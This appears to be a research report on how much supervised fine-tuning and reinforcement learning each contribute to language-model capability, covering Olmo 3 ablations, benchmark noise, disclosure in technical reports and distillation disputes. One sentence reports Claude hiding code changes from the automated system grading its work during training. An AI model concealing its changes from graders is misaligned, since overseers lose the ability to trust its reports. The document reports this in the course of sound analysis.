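Each preference pair matched an answer from Qwen3 32B with a worse one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Using Qwen3 32B's traces for more SFT instead made Olmo 3 worse. The usefulness of a set of answers therefore depends on the training method, so we can't divide the credit neatly between the data and the method. RL also improved the model more after preference tuning than directly after SFT, which shows that the stages interacted.

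Several other things make the table hard to interpret:

- It starts after SFT, so it doesn't show what SFT added to the base model.
- The base model had already trained on reasoning traces. In a test on an intermediate version of the mid-training mix, including traces and instruction data raised the average math score from 43.1% to 48.7%, with the total number of tokens held constant.
- The team used its evaluation suite to help choose the SFT and preference-tuning checkpoints, which may have flattered those scores slightly.
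- To choose RL problems, the team had the 7B model attempt each one eight times before RL and removed those it solved more than 62.5% of the time. The RL data therefore depended on the earlier stages.
- RL included practice with the same kinds of constraints that IFEval and IFBench test. The big gains there are partly the result of direct practice.

### Comparing developers

Olmo 3's level of detail is rare. In *Lecture 5* of a course on post-training, Lambert describes MiMo, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, as one of the only open-weight reasoning models with clear intermediate checkpoints from post-training.

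Researchers can also compare Olmo 3 7B with models that stop after SFT. OpenThinker3-7B and DeepSeek's distilled 7B model had no RL of their own, and Ettinger and colleagues tested both with the same software they used for Olmo 3 7B.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v3 | ZebraLogic | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled 7B model | 54.9% | 40.2% | 58.8% | 26.1% | 59.6% |
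| OpenThinker3-7B | 67.7% | 57.2% | 68.0% | 34.9% | 51.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 69.6% | 57.6% | 67.8% | 57.9% | 77.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B after preference tuning | 74.6% | 62.7% | 75.1% | 60.6% | 75.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B after RL | 71.6% | 64.6% | 75.2% | 66.5% | 88.2% |

The two models without RL differ by 17 points on AIME 2025, while preference tuning and RL together added only 7 points to Olmo 3. So a developer comparing finished models could easily mistake a better SFT dataset for better RL.

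OpenThinker3 and Olmo 3 had different base models but almost the same math and coding scores after SFT, probably because the Olmo team reused much of OpenThinker3's training data. Olmo 3's SFT set also included a lot of instruction-following data, which would explain its much higher IFEval score.

"RL" can also mean different procedures. According to Lambert, Microsoft's developers chose problems of suitable difficulty for Phi-4-reasoning before RL began. Mistral's developers adjusted the problems for Magistral during training, skipping those that had become too easy, and also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language. The RL gains in the two reports therefore aren't directly comparable, even if both models were equally good after SFT.

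Newer recipes make it even harder to separate the contribution of each stage. Lambert writes in *Q&A 3*, a set of answers to viewers of the course, that post-training in industry has "a shocking number of stages", with models branching and merging along the way. For MiMo-V2-Flash, for example, Xiaomi trained separate specialists in areas such as math, coding and search, then used on-policy distillation to combine them in one model. If RL improved a specialist and the final model learned from it, the credit could go to RL or to distillation. Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade has a simpler sequence, with SFT followed by a separate RL stage for each subject.

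A full set of ablations quickly becomes impractical as stages are added. If each stage can be included or left out, two stages require four versions of the model and six require 64. The number of stages is also debatable, since Lambert calls mid-training and SFT "almost indistinguishable in some ways".

### Pretraining and post-training at the frontier

The best public evidence from the largest developers separates pretraining from later stages. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 base models, which measures how well each predicts unseen text, with lower loss meaning better prediction. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with Anthropic's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stresses that this loss doesn't depend on RL.

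Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures below come from a Chinese report on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
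| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the losses of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models aren't comparable because each company used its own data and units. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one. Comparing models from the same company is safer.

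The three Claude models have equal losses, but their scores rise by 10.5 points. The effect is larger for the OpenAI models, where o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better base model than o3 by this measure but scores 12 points lower, so post-training can outweigh a substantial improvement in pretraining.

These figures fill three cells of another two-by-two table, if we assume that GPT-4.5's post-training resembled GPT-4o's. GPT-4o, which has the older base and ordinary post-training, scored 127. A better base added 10 points (GPT-4.5), and reasoning-focused post-training added 22 (o3). The missing cell, GPT-4.5's base with o3's post-training, would be 159 if the gains added up, but it could be higher or lower if they interact.

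The loss is measured on the base model and the capability score on the finished model. SFT, preference tuning and RL all happen in between, so the data can't separate the effect of SFT from that of RL. A reasoning model also writes a long trace before it answers, so some of the gain comes from extra computation at test time.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits RL with much of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3. That is plausible given how reasoning models are usually built, but the numbers would be the same if SFT on reasoning traces had contributed more of the improvement. Kaplan likewise calls RL "the second stage of training", which doesn't count SFT as a separate stage.

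Base models with equal loss may not be equally capable, either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post from the evaluation organization METR, says that OpenAI measured its loss on a fixed sample of its own code. Two models could predict that code equally well even if one had seen far more worked math problems. Mao and colleagues' experiments with OLMo 2 showed that checkpoints with the same starting score can respond very differently to RL.

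机器之心 also reports Kaplan's warning that developers could manipulate the measure if they agreed to limit it. They could change how they lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining, which would make the loss look worse without hurting the model's results after RL. They could also move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, so that some of what a report called RL would be imitation.

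### How much of a difference is noise?

Many gains that researchers attribute to SFT or RL are only a few points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores change for reasons unrelated to training. They tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three math benchmarks, changing one setting at a time.

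| What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random seed, which controls the model's choices among likely tokens | 5 to 15 points |
| Sampling temperature | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens | Up to 8 points |
| Hardware | Up to 8 points on AIME 2024 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the 5 to 15 points as standard deviations. But with 30 problems, random choices alone can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points, so the largest figures are probably differences between the best and worst runs.

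Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the published results they reviewed used very different test conditions. Some teams averaged 64 attempts per problem and others made one. Limits on answer length ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. The researchers recommend averaging at least 10 runs on small benchmarks.

Averaging 32 attempts at each of AIME's 30 problems removes only some of the noise, because the score still depends on which problems the test includes. For a model that solves 70% of such problems, the choice of problems could produce a standard error of up to about 8 points. This matters less when researchers compare two checkpoints on the same test, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores.

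The Olmo 3 scores are fairly stable by these standards. Ettinger and colleagues found that scores on repeated tests had an average standard deviation of 0.54 points on AIME 2024, with 32 attempts per problem, and 1.48 points on GPQA. The first 750 steps of RL raised the 32B model's AIME 2024 score by 0.8 points, about as much as two tests of the same model would typically differ by chance. The 4.6-point gain after 2,300 steps is much too large to be testing noise. The changes on GPQA are too small to interpret.

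#### Training the same model twice

Repeated tests of one checkpoint don't show how much the result would change if the developer trained the model again. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one SFT setup three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which affected the starting values of the added weights and the order of the examples. The models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a Greek reasoning test. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or recipe. They had already spent several weeks building new datasets to explain such differences.

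To find out how many runs a reliable comparison needs, they used a standard formula:

$$n\gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of training runs for each version, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, and $\Delta$ is the true difference between the versions. The two constants give a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the standard deviation is 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per version, and detecting 3.2 points takes about 40.

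Measuring an interaction is harder because it combines the noise from several models. With the same standard deviation, detecting Model A's 10-point interaction would take about seven runs each of the SFT, RL and combined versions, or 21 in total. Developers of large models can't afford that many runs, and most published comparisons use one run per version.

The 4.4-point figure is itself uncertain because it comes from three runs, one of which did much worse than the others. The models were also an unusual kind, and the team trained only a small set of added weights. Other setups may be more stable, but researchers can't know that without repeating some runs.

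#### Format and leaked test questions

Some measurement errors consistently favor one stage. If a scoring program accepts only one answer format, a stage that teaches the format will seem to improve reasoning. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's worst run, 41% of answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs.

The Olmo team saw an extreme case during mid-training experiments. When the training data included special markers for chat turns, the model began writing them in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4% to 0%. When ordinary text replaced the markers, it scored 46.0%. The model could still do most of the math, but the scoring program could no longer find its answers.

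Leaked test questions are harder to correct for. Ettinger and colleagues found whole test sets in widely used training data, so they ran mid-training twice, with and without the leaked material. Leakage raised some scores substantially, including on Minerva, a math benchmark. On GSM8K, however, the model scored higher without the leaked material, even though that material included the entire test. The leaked questions were apparently in a different format from the test. Researchers who find a leak therefore can't tell from that alone how much it changed the score, or whether a later stage will help the model recall the answers.

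Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under uniform conditions. Further RL on small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 brought little or no statistically significant improvement. RL on base models worked better, but RL-trained models did much worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, which suggests that some of the earlier gains were specific to the 2024 test. SFT improved models more consistently.

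Those results are from April 2025, and many of the RL models had only 1.5 billion parameters. Nvidia's RL raised the AIME 2025 score of DeepSeek's distilled 7B model by almost 15 points, which is hard to explain as noise. The early results therefore probably reflect small or weak RL runs more than a general limit on RL after distillation.

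## What do technical reports say about the two stages?

Most developers name both SFT and RL in their technical reports, or at least name the data they used for them. They usually leave out how much of each they used and how much each one improved the model. The gaps are largest for closed models, whose weights are private.

The amount of detail about training also depends on the type of document. Developers of open-weight models often publish a technical report, a paper about how they built the model. Developers of closed models usually publish a system card or model card, which concentrates on capabilities and safety tests and describes training only briefly. Some also publish a summary of their training data for the European Union.

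### Seven models compared

To judge what SFT and RL each contributed, a reader needs to know whether there was an SFT stage, how many examples it used, who or what wrote the answers, and how much RL was done. The reader also needs to see the scores after each stage, any ablations and, ideally, the training data.

The table applies this list to seven models. The GPT-6 Astra entries come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and its EU summary, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The Claude Opus 5.5 entries come from the summary on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026). The Google entries come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, and from Google's EU summary for Gemma 4. For these five models, "not stated" means that the passages about training don't give the detail, but a long system card could still mention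 it elsewhere. The DeepSeek-R1 entries use the Nature version.

| Model | SFT stage | SFT examples | Who wrote the answers | Amount of RL | Scores after each stage | Ablations | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (closed, 2026) | Not stated | Not stated | AI models and professionals wrote some training data, stage not stated | RL named, no amount | Not stated | Not stated | General description |
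| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed, 2026) | Not stated | Not stated | "Other models" wrote some training data, stage not stated | RL not named | Not stated | Not stated | General description |
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed, 2025) | Implied | Not stated | Not stated | RL named, no amount | Not stated | Not stated | General description |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (closed, 2025) | Implied | Not stated | Not stated | RL named, no amount | Not stated | Not stated | General description |
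| Gemma 4 (open-weight, 2026) | Implied | Not stated | Not stated | RL data named, no amount | Not stated | Not stated | General description |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight, 2025) | Yes, two | Thousands, then about 800,000 | Mostly DeepSeek's own models, with some human rewriting | 1,700 steps in the second RL stage | Yes | Some, but none of the cold start | A sample |
| Olmo 3 (fully open, 2025) | Yes | About 2.25 million | Other models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | 750 steps, later 2,300 (32B model) | Yes, from SFT onward | Several | Public |

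"Implied" means Google lists "instruction tuning data" among its post-training data but doesn't say it ran a separate SFT stage. Instruction tuning is normally a form of SFT, so it is fairly safe to infer that Google used SFT.

Developers disclose their use of RL more often than any other item, and every developer here except Anthropic names it. They disclose SFT second most often. None of the five entries for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gives a number for either stage, a score measured between the stages, or an ablation.

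Open-weight models don't always come with a fuller account of their training than closed ones. Gemma 4's weights are public, but Google describes its post-training data in almost the same words it uses for the closed Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek-R1 is also open-weight, and DeepSeek disclosed far more about its training. How much a developer discloses seems to depend more on its habits than on whether the weights are public.

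Nvidia's paper on AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 also gives a fairly full account. It states the number of SFT traces, names DeepSeek-R1 as their source, and reports scores before and after RL. The Olmo 3 report comes closest to covering everything on the list.

The comparison covers only a few developers and does not always use their newest documents. For example, the Gemini 3 Pro card dates from November 2025, but Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists many later cards, including one for Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026.

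### The vaguest and fullest descriptions

Anthropic's description is the vaguest. According to its summary, Opus 5.5 was pretrained and then "underwent substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant with the values in Anthropic's published constitution. The summaries for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 repeat the sentence with the name changed. The sentence would be equally true of a model trained with only SFT, only RL, or a dozen alternating stages.

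Anthropic's full system cards are much longer, but training takes up little of them. In the contents list of the Claude Opus 5 card, the sections on training data and process, crowd workers and usage policy all start on page 10, so the section on training data and process is less than a page long.

OpenAI is a little more specific. It writes in the training section of its card that "OpenAI reasoning models are trained to reason through reinforcement learning" and that they learn to try different strategies and recognize mistakes. But this passage describes OpenAI's reasoning models in general and gives no details of Astra's training. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, likewise credits work on pretraining, RL and alignment without mentioning SFT.

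The same card gives more detail about safety training. OpenAI reports that it changed the mix of pretraining data and the grading during RL to improve alignment, added protections for teenagers during post-training, and used an automated attacker to train the model against malicious instructions. It also kept some attackers out of training to test whether the model could resist unfamiliar ones. The card still gives no amounts, but it shows that a system card can describe specific changes to training.

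Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) credits "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation", which could refer to SFT, RL, both or something else. According to the model card, the model is based on Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a reader who wants its full training history also has to read earlier cards.

Of the closed models in the table, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think has the fullest description, from August 2025. Google DeepMind reports using new RL techniques that can draw on "multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data", and giving the model access to "a curated corpus of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems".

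Even this doesn't make clear how the solutions were used, which is the most important point. "Access to" a set of solutions could mean that the model imitated them in SFT, that RL used them as hints or reference answers, or that the model could look them up while working. Only the first is SFT. DeepSeek, by contrast, breaks down R1's SFT data by subject, so it is clear that the data was used for SFT.

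### "Not stated" and "not done"

A report's failure to mention SFT is weak evidence that the developer skipped it. DeepSeek skipped SFT for R1-Zero and presented this as a central finding. OpenAI does not claim to have skipped SFT for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI writes in its EU summary that Astra "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". This means OpenAI didn't build Astra by further training an earlier model, but it doesn't rule out an SFT stage after Astra's own pretraining.

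The rest of the summary suggests that OpenAI had suitable data for one. The company generated training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, as well as with its own and third-party specialized models. The specialized models may have written examples for reasoning, coding and following instructions. OpenAI also hired experienced professionals to create data based on real office work.

But we can't tell from this which stage of training used which data. A worked solution from GPT-5.6 could have been a demonstration in SFT or ordinary text in mid-training, and a problem written by a professional could have been an RL task. The only size OpenAI gives for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", the top range on the EU form, and it covers all the training data together.

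The Anthropic summary contains a similar clue about RL. Its training entry doesn't mention RL, but its honesty section describes training exercises in which Claude hid code changes from the automated system grading its work. This sounds like RL with verifiable rewards, so Anthropic very likely used RL, but a reader can infer this only from a safety test.

### How open-weight developers support their claims

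Türkoğlu's larger study, *The novelty exposed* (2026), gives a better idea of what is normal for open-weight models. It examined 40 technical reports and recorded what their authors presented as new, whether they had tested it and what they disclosed about training.

The sample came from Hugging Face's transformers library, a widely used collection of code for running language models. In November 2026 the library contained 171 model designs of the relevant type. The documentation for 91 of them linked to a paper, and 64 papers met the study's criteria. Türkoğlu drew 40 of those at random, representing each period from 2020 to 2026 roughly in proportion.

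Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, separately read and coded each report, and had to support every answer with an exact quotation and page number. A program checked that the quotations were real, and Grok 4.7 settled disagreements.

Authors of 28 reports presented at least one part of the architecture or training as new, making 73 such claims in total.

| Evidence for the claim | Number of claims | Share |
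|---|---|---|
| Controlled comparison, with model size, data and training tokens held fixed | 19 | 26% |
| Comparison in which other things also changed | 20 | 27% |
| No comparison | 34 | 47% |

Türkoğlu sees no clear trend over time in the use of controlled comparisons. They supported only 3 of the 30 claims from 2025 and 2026, a smaller share than in earlier reports, but 9 of those 30 claims came from a single report, on LongCat-Flash, which had no controlled comparisons.

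Only 4 of the 40 reports mentioned more than one training run or gave the spread between runs. None of the 26 reports published since the start of 2024 did so, and that period includes all the recent reasoning models.

Twenty-nine reports gave the number of pretraining tokens and 12 gave the amount of training compute, but only 2 described the data mixture well enough for someone else to rebuild it. Only one report, on the Allen Institute's OLMoE, included all three. The table shows results for some of the better-known developers.

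| Report | Claims with a controlled test | Pretraining tokens | Compute | Data mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE (Allen Institute, 2024) | 4 of 4 | Yes | Yes | Full |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2 of 3 | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| Kimi Linear (Moonshot AI, 2025) | 1 of 2 | Yes | No | Partial |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai, 2025) | 0 of 2 | Yes | No | Partial |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | 0 of 3 | Yes | No | Partial |

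DeepSeek disclosed the training compute for V3 but not for V4, and it tested fewer of V4's new ideas in controlled experiments. A developer's past openness may not continue, though two reports are too few to establish a trend. The random sample didn't include a report on Alibaba's Qwen models.

#### What the study can't tell us

The study did not code SFT and RL separately. A new RL method would count as a training claim if a report presented it as new, and so would a new way to schedule pretraining, so the 26% figure isn't the share of SFT or RL claims that developers tested. The token counts also cover only pretraining, so a report could get a "yes" for them without giving the size of its SFT set.

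Many of the 40 models are also not reasoning models, since the sample goes back to 2020 and includes older designs such as ELECTRA and BigBird. The sample leaves out the 80 model designs with no linked paper, which probably have the poorest documentation, so disclosure across the whole library may be lower than in the sample.

The coding is uncertain too, since no person has checked it. The two main coders agreed fairly well on the type of evidence for each claim, with a kappa of 0.67 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But that figure covers only the 51 claims that both coders found. Another 53 claims that only one of them found were sent to Grok. The coders agreed less on the data mixture, with a kappa of 0.30.

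Disclosure of the data mixture is hard to code. Türkoğlu measured only what was in each report, so a developer that publishes the details elsewhere can look less open than it is. For example, the study records the report on the first OLMo model as giving no mixture, although the Allen Institute released that model's training data.

Türkoğlu also stresses that an untested claim may be true.

### Model cards for fine-tuned models

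People outside the large developers do much of the SFT, adapting existing models and sharing the results. Their documentation has a different weakness. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) surveyed the model cards of 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face in October 2026, covering the 100 most downloaded and a random 200 from the next 4,900.

| Information on the card | Random sample | Most downloaded |
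|---|---|---|
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | 65% | 34% |
| Random seed | 56% | 22% |
| Evaluation scores | 73% | 49% |
| Results from more than one training run | 1.5% (3 cards) | 0% |
| How often training fails | 0% | 0% |

These cards often contain the technical settings that closed developers leave out, partly because Hugging Face's training software fills them in automatically. Half of the cards in the random sample used its auto-filled template, and when a card listed a seed, it was usually the default value of 42. The most popular models had less complete cards, many in their own formats.

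Almost every score came from a single run, and publishers sometimes chose the best of several runs. According to two cards, the released model was the best of three seeds, but neither card included the other two scores.

To find out how much this matters, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to detect false answers, using four amounts of training data. They ran each of the 36 combinations 59 times, or 2,124 runs in total. With RoBERTa-large, an older and fairly small model, and 2,000 examples, most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required standard and several scored close to chance. The average doesn't show this, because it falls between the good and bad runs, at a score almost no run achieved.

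A developer who runs a recipe 59 times without a failure can be fairly confident that its failure rate is below 5%. If the recipe failed 5% of the time, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. After only one successful run, the failure rate could still be almost anything.

This experiment trained models to classify answers, so its failure rates don't apply to SFT on long reasoning traces. The same reporting problem affects large developers, whose scores after SFT or RL also usually come from one run. A developer that tried several runs and released the best could make a stage look more effective than it usually is.

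### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index rewards

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of companies. The researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each type of information a company adequately disclosed. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the researchers changed many indicators and added companies. Some companies did stop disclosing information, though. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

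IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Open weights again did not reliably predict a high score. Among companies with open flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta published no technical report for its flagship, Llama 4.

A company's total score doesn't show how much it discloses about SFT and RL, either. More than a third of the indicators cover what happens after a model's release, such as who uses it and how the company enforces its rules. DeepSeek is in the low-scoring group of open developers, yet its account of R1 is much fuller than the account of any closed model in the first table.

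Two of the 100 indicators deal directly with the training stages. One is for disclosing all the stages, and the other is for disclosing each stage's purpose or how it changed the model. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which gives the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, shows how little a company needs to disclose to earn both points.

Google listed three stages: data filtering combined with pretraining, SFT, and RL from human feedback. It said that SFT and RL align the model with Google's policies "alongside with enabling other capabilities". The scorers awarded both points, although Google didn't explain in either answer how Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, learned to reason.

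Google also earned points for describing its synthetic data. It named earlier and current Gemini models as the source and explained, again in the context of safety, that for SFT it collects prompts that provoke harmful behavior and then revises the responses. It gave no figures for data size or compute, so it received no points for those. In total, Google earned 8 of the 34 points available for information about how it built the model.

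The index scores companies on whether they disclose the amount of data by type, such as text or images, and the total compute across all stages. A company could earn full marks for both, list its stages and explain their purpose without disclosing how much SFT or RL it used. It can earn the point for explaining purpose with a sentence about the aim of each stage, or by publishing test results from before and after each stage, which would be far more useful to researchers.

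## Why do developers leave the details out?

Developers rarely say why their technical reports leave out the details of SFT and RL, though a few have explained why they withhold other information about training. Other explanations are inferences, and none accounts for every omission.

| Explanation | Who has given it | Gap it explains best |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial secrecy | Anthropic and xAI, about other information | Missing recipes and data |
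| Risk of speeding up other developers | Anthropic, about other information | Missing recipes and data |
| Traces from a rival's model | No developer (inferred from accusations) | Missing sources for SFT data |
| Legal exposure | An outside critic | Missing sources for text that people wrote |
| Cost | A researcher, as a conjecture | Missing ablations |
| Blurred boundaries between stages | Inferred from what developers put in mid-training | Missing SFT stages |
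| Publication incentives | A researcher, as a conjecture | More attention to RL than to SFT |

### Secrecy and the risk of helping rivals

Anthropic has given the clearest statement of why it withholds details. In 2026 it gave METR access to internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

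A committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic to justify withholding information. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of December 4 that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. White refused to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

Outsiders can't tell which of the two reasons matters more, because a company would redact the same passages for either one. The redactions also covered evidence about the pace of research. These redactions show how Anthropic thinks about disclosure, but don't directly explain why its system cards include so little about SFT and RL.

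Publishing these details could help rivals. After DeepSeek published R1's weights and training method, Nvidia and the Allen Institute both used R1's traces for SFT, and many research teams tried DeepSeek's zero-RL approach on other models. A company that published as much about a stronger model could expect others to use its work in the same way.

But secrecy doesn't explain the most basic gaps well. OpenAI described SFT followed by RL in 2022, so a developer protects very little by not saying whether a new model had an SFT stage. Secrecy also doesn't explain why companies in the same market disclose such different amounts. DeepSeek competes with Google and OpenAI, yet it published the size of R1's second SFT set and scores for the checkpoints between stages.

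### Traces from a rival's model

A developer that collected reasoning traces from a rival's model, against the rival's terms of use, would have an obvious reason to describe its SFT data vaguely. No developer has admitted to collecting traces this way, but US companies and officials accused several Chinese developers of doing so in 2026.

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in a February post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

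According to Anthropic, DeepSeek collected step-by-step reasoning, which would be useful for SFT, and had Claude grade answers, which would supply a reward for RL. Anthropic adds that companies can use a rival's model to write problems for RL. A developer could therefore truthfully credit RL for its model's reasoning even if it had depended on a rival's model.

Other accusations followed:

- In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign against it so far. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, cite a Reuters report on the letter. They write for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.
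- In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing US technology through distillation. US officials said that Moonshot had distilled models including Claude Fable 5, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.
- On September 8, the FBI and two other US agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in a joint advisory. They said that the practice had gone on since at least late 2024, as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports.
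- On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports. OpenAI said that it had stopped a campaign in July to extract its models' reasoning, and that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity.

#### The replies

China's Foreign Ministry called the US agencies' claims unfounded. According to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), the Commerce Ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, and accused the US of a double standard. Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports that in July, Beijing had accused US companies of training their models on Chinese data.

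The accused companies have said less. Alibaba had not replied to Global Times by the time it published its article in June, and none of the four companies in the September advisory immediately replied to the Associated Press. DeepSeek had earlier told Nature's reviewers that it did not copy reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, gave the most specific reply. Xian pointed out that Fable 5 became public on July 1 and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 15, and that two weeks is far too little time to train a new frontier model.

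That is a good argument against Moonshot having built all of K3 on Fable's output, but it doesn't rule out a late round of SFT. By DeepSeek's figures, all of R1's post-training took about 41,000 GPU hours, or less than four days on 512 GPUs. The officials also accused Moonshot of distilling other US models, and the 15-day limit may not apply to those.

#### What the public evidence establishes

Both sides agree that distillation is normal. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method", but objects to companies using fake accounts to copy a competitor. Some of the experts Shen cites say this isn't theft, because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. If they are right, the companies may have broken a contract without stealing intellectual property.

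Outsiders can't check who did what. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, account metadata and other technical signs, and traced some accounts to individual researchers, but its post doesn't include the evidence itself. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI published no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to add any "for security reasons".

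The public evidence also doesn't show how much any released model gained. Anthropic says that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it gives no measurement.

A vague description of SFT data is therefore weak evidence of copying. OpenAI and Anthropic, who made the accusations, don't give the size or makeup of their own SFT sets either. Nvidia and the Allen Institute did name DeepSeek-R1 as a source of traces, but R1 is an open-weight model, so naming it doesn't suggest that they broke a rival's rules.

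The dispute does suggest that reasoning traces are valuable. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from users, and it would have less incentive to do so if rivals could gain little by imitating it.

### Copyright and personal data

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright lawsuits have encouraged developers to be secretive about training data. A detailed list of sources could help an author prove that a developer had used a particular book. One of the cases Orr links to, Bartz v. Anthropic, ended in a settlement.

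This explanation fits pretraining better than SFT. Other models generate most reasoning traces, so fewer authors can claim rights to them. But people often write the problems that the traces solve. DeepSeek took coding problems from competition sites and math problems from past competitions, and publishing a full list of these problems could raise questions about permission.

Privacy could be another reason developers leave details out, since they also train on conversations with users. OpenAI lists user data among its sources in its California disclosure but, according to Orr, doesn't say whether it included any private information. No developer has publicly given privacy as its reason for saying little about SFT, so this is an inference.

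Neither kind of legal risk explains why developers leave out the number of RL steps or the scores between training stages, because those figures wouldn't reveal whose work or personal information a developer had used.

### What would the missing experiments cost?

Türkoğlu suggests that developers run few controlled tests partly because the tests use computing power that could go into the released model. This is conjecture, but we can estimate the size of the problem from DeepSeek's published costs.

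DeepSeek has already done one full RL run without SFT, to make R1-Zero. The missing experiment is to repeat R1's later stages without the cold start. R1's training and SFT data together cost about $92,000, so one repeat should cost no more than that. The table compares the cost of such experiments with the roughly $6 million DeepSeek spent on the base model.

| Experiment | Estimated cost | Share of the base model's cost |
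|---|---|---|
| RL without SFT, once, as for R1-Zero | $202,000 | 3% |
| R1's stages without the cold start, once | Up to $92,000 | 1.5% |
| R1's stages, three times with the cold start and three times without | Up to $552,000 | 9% |
| R1's stages, 11 times with the cold start and 11 times without | Up to $2 million | 34% |

The last row uses the number of runs needed to detect a difference of about 6 points, according to Kirouane and Petrocheilos's formula. They estimated the noise from much smaller training runs, so R1 might need more or fewer repeats.

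These figures leave out salaries and failed attempts. A fair test would also need some tuning, because the best RL settings may differ between models with and without a cold start. Even so, DeepSeek could afford a single ablation, though a statistically reliable one would have been much harder to afford.

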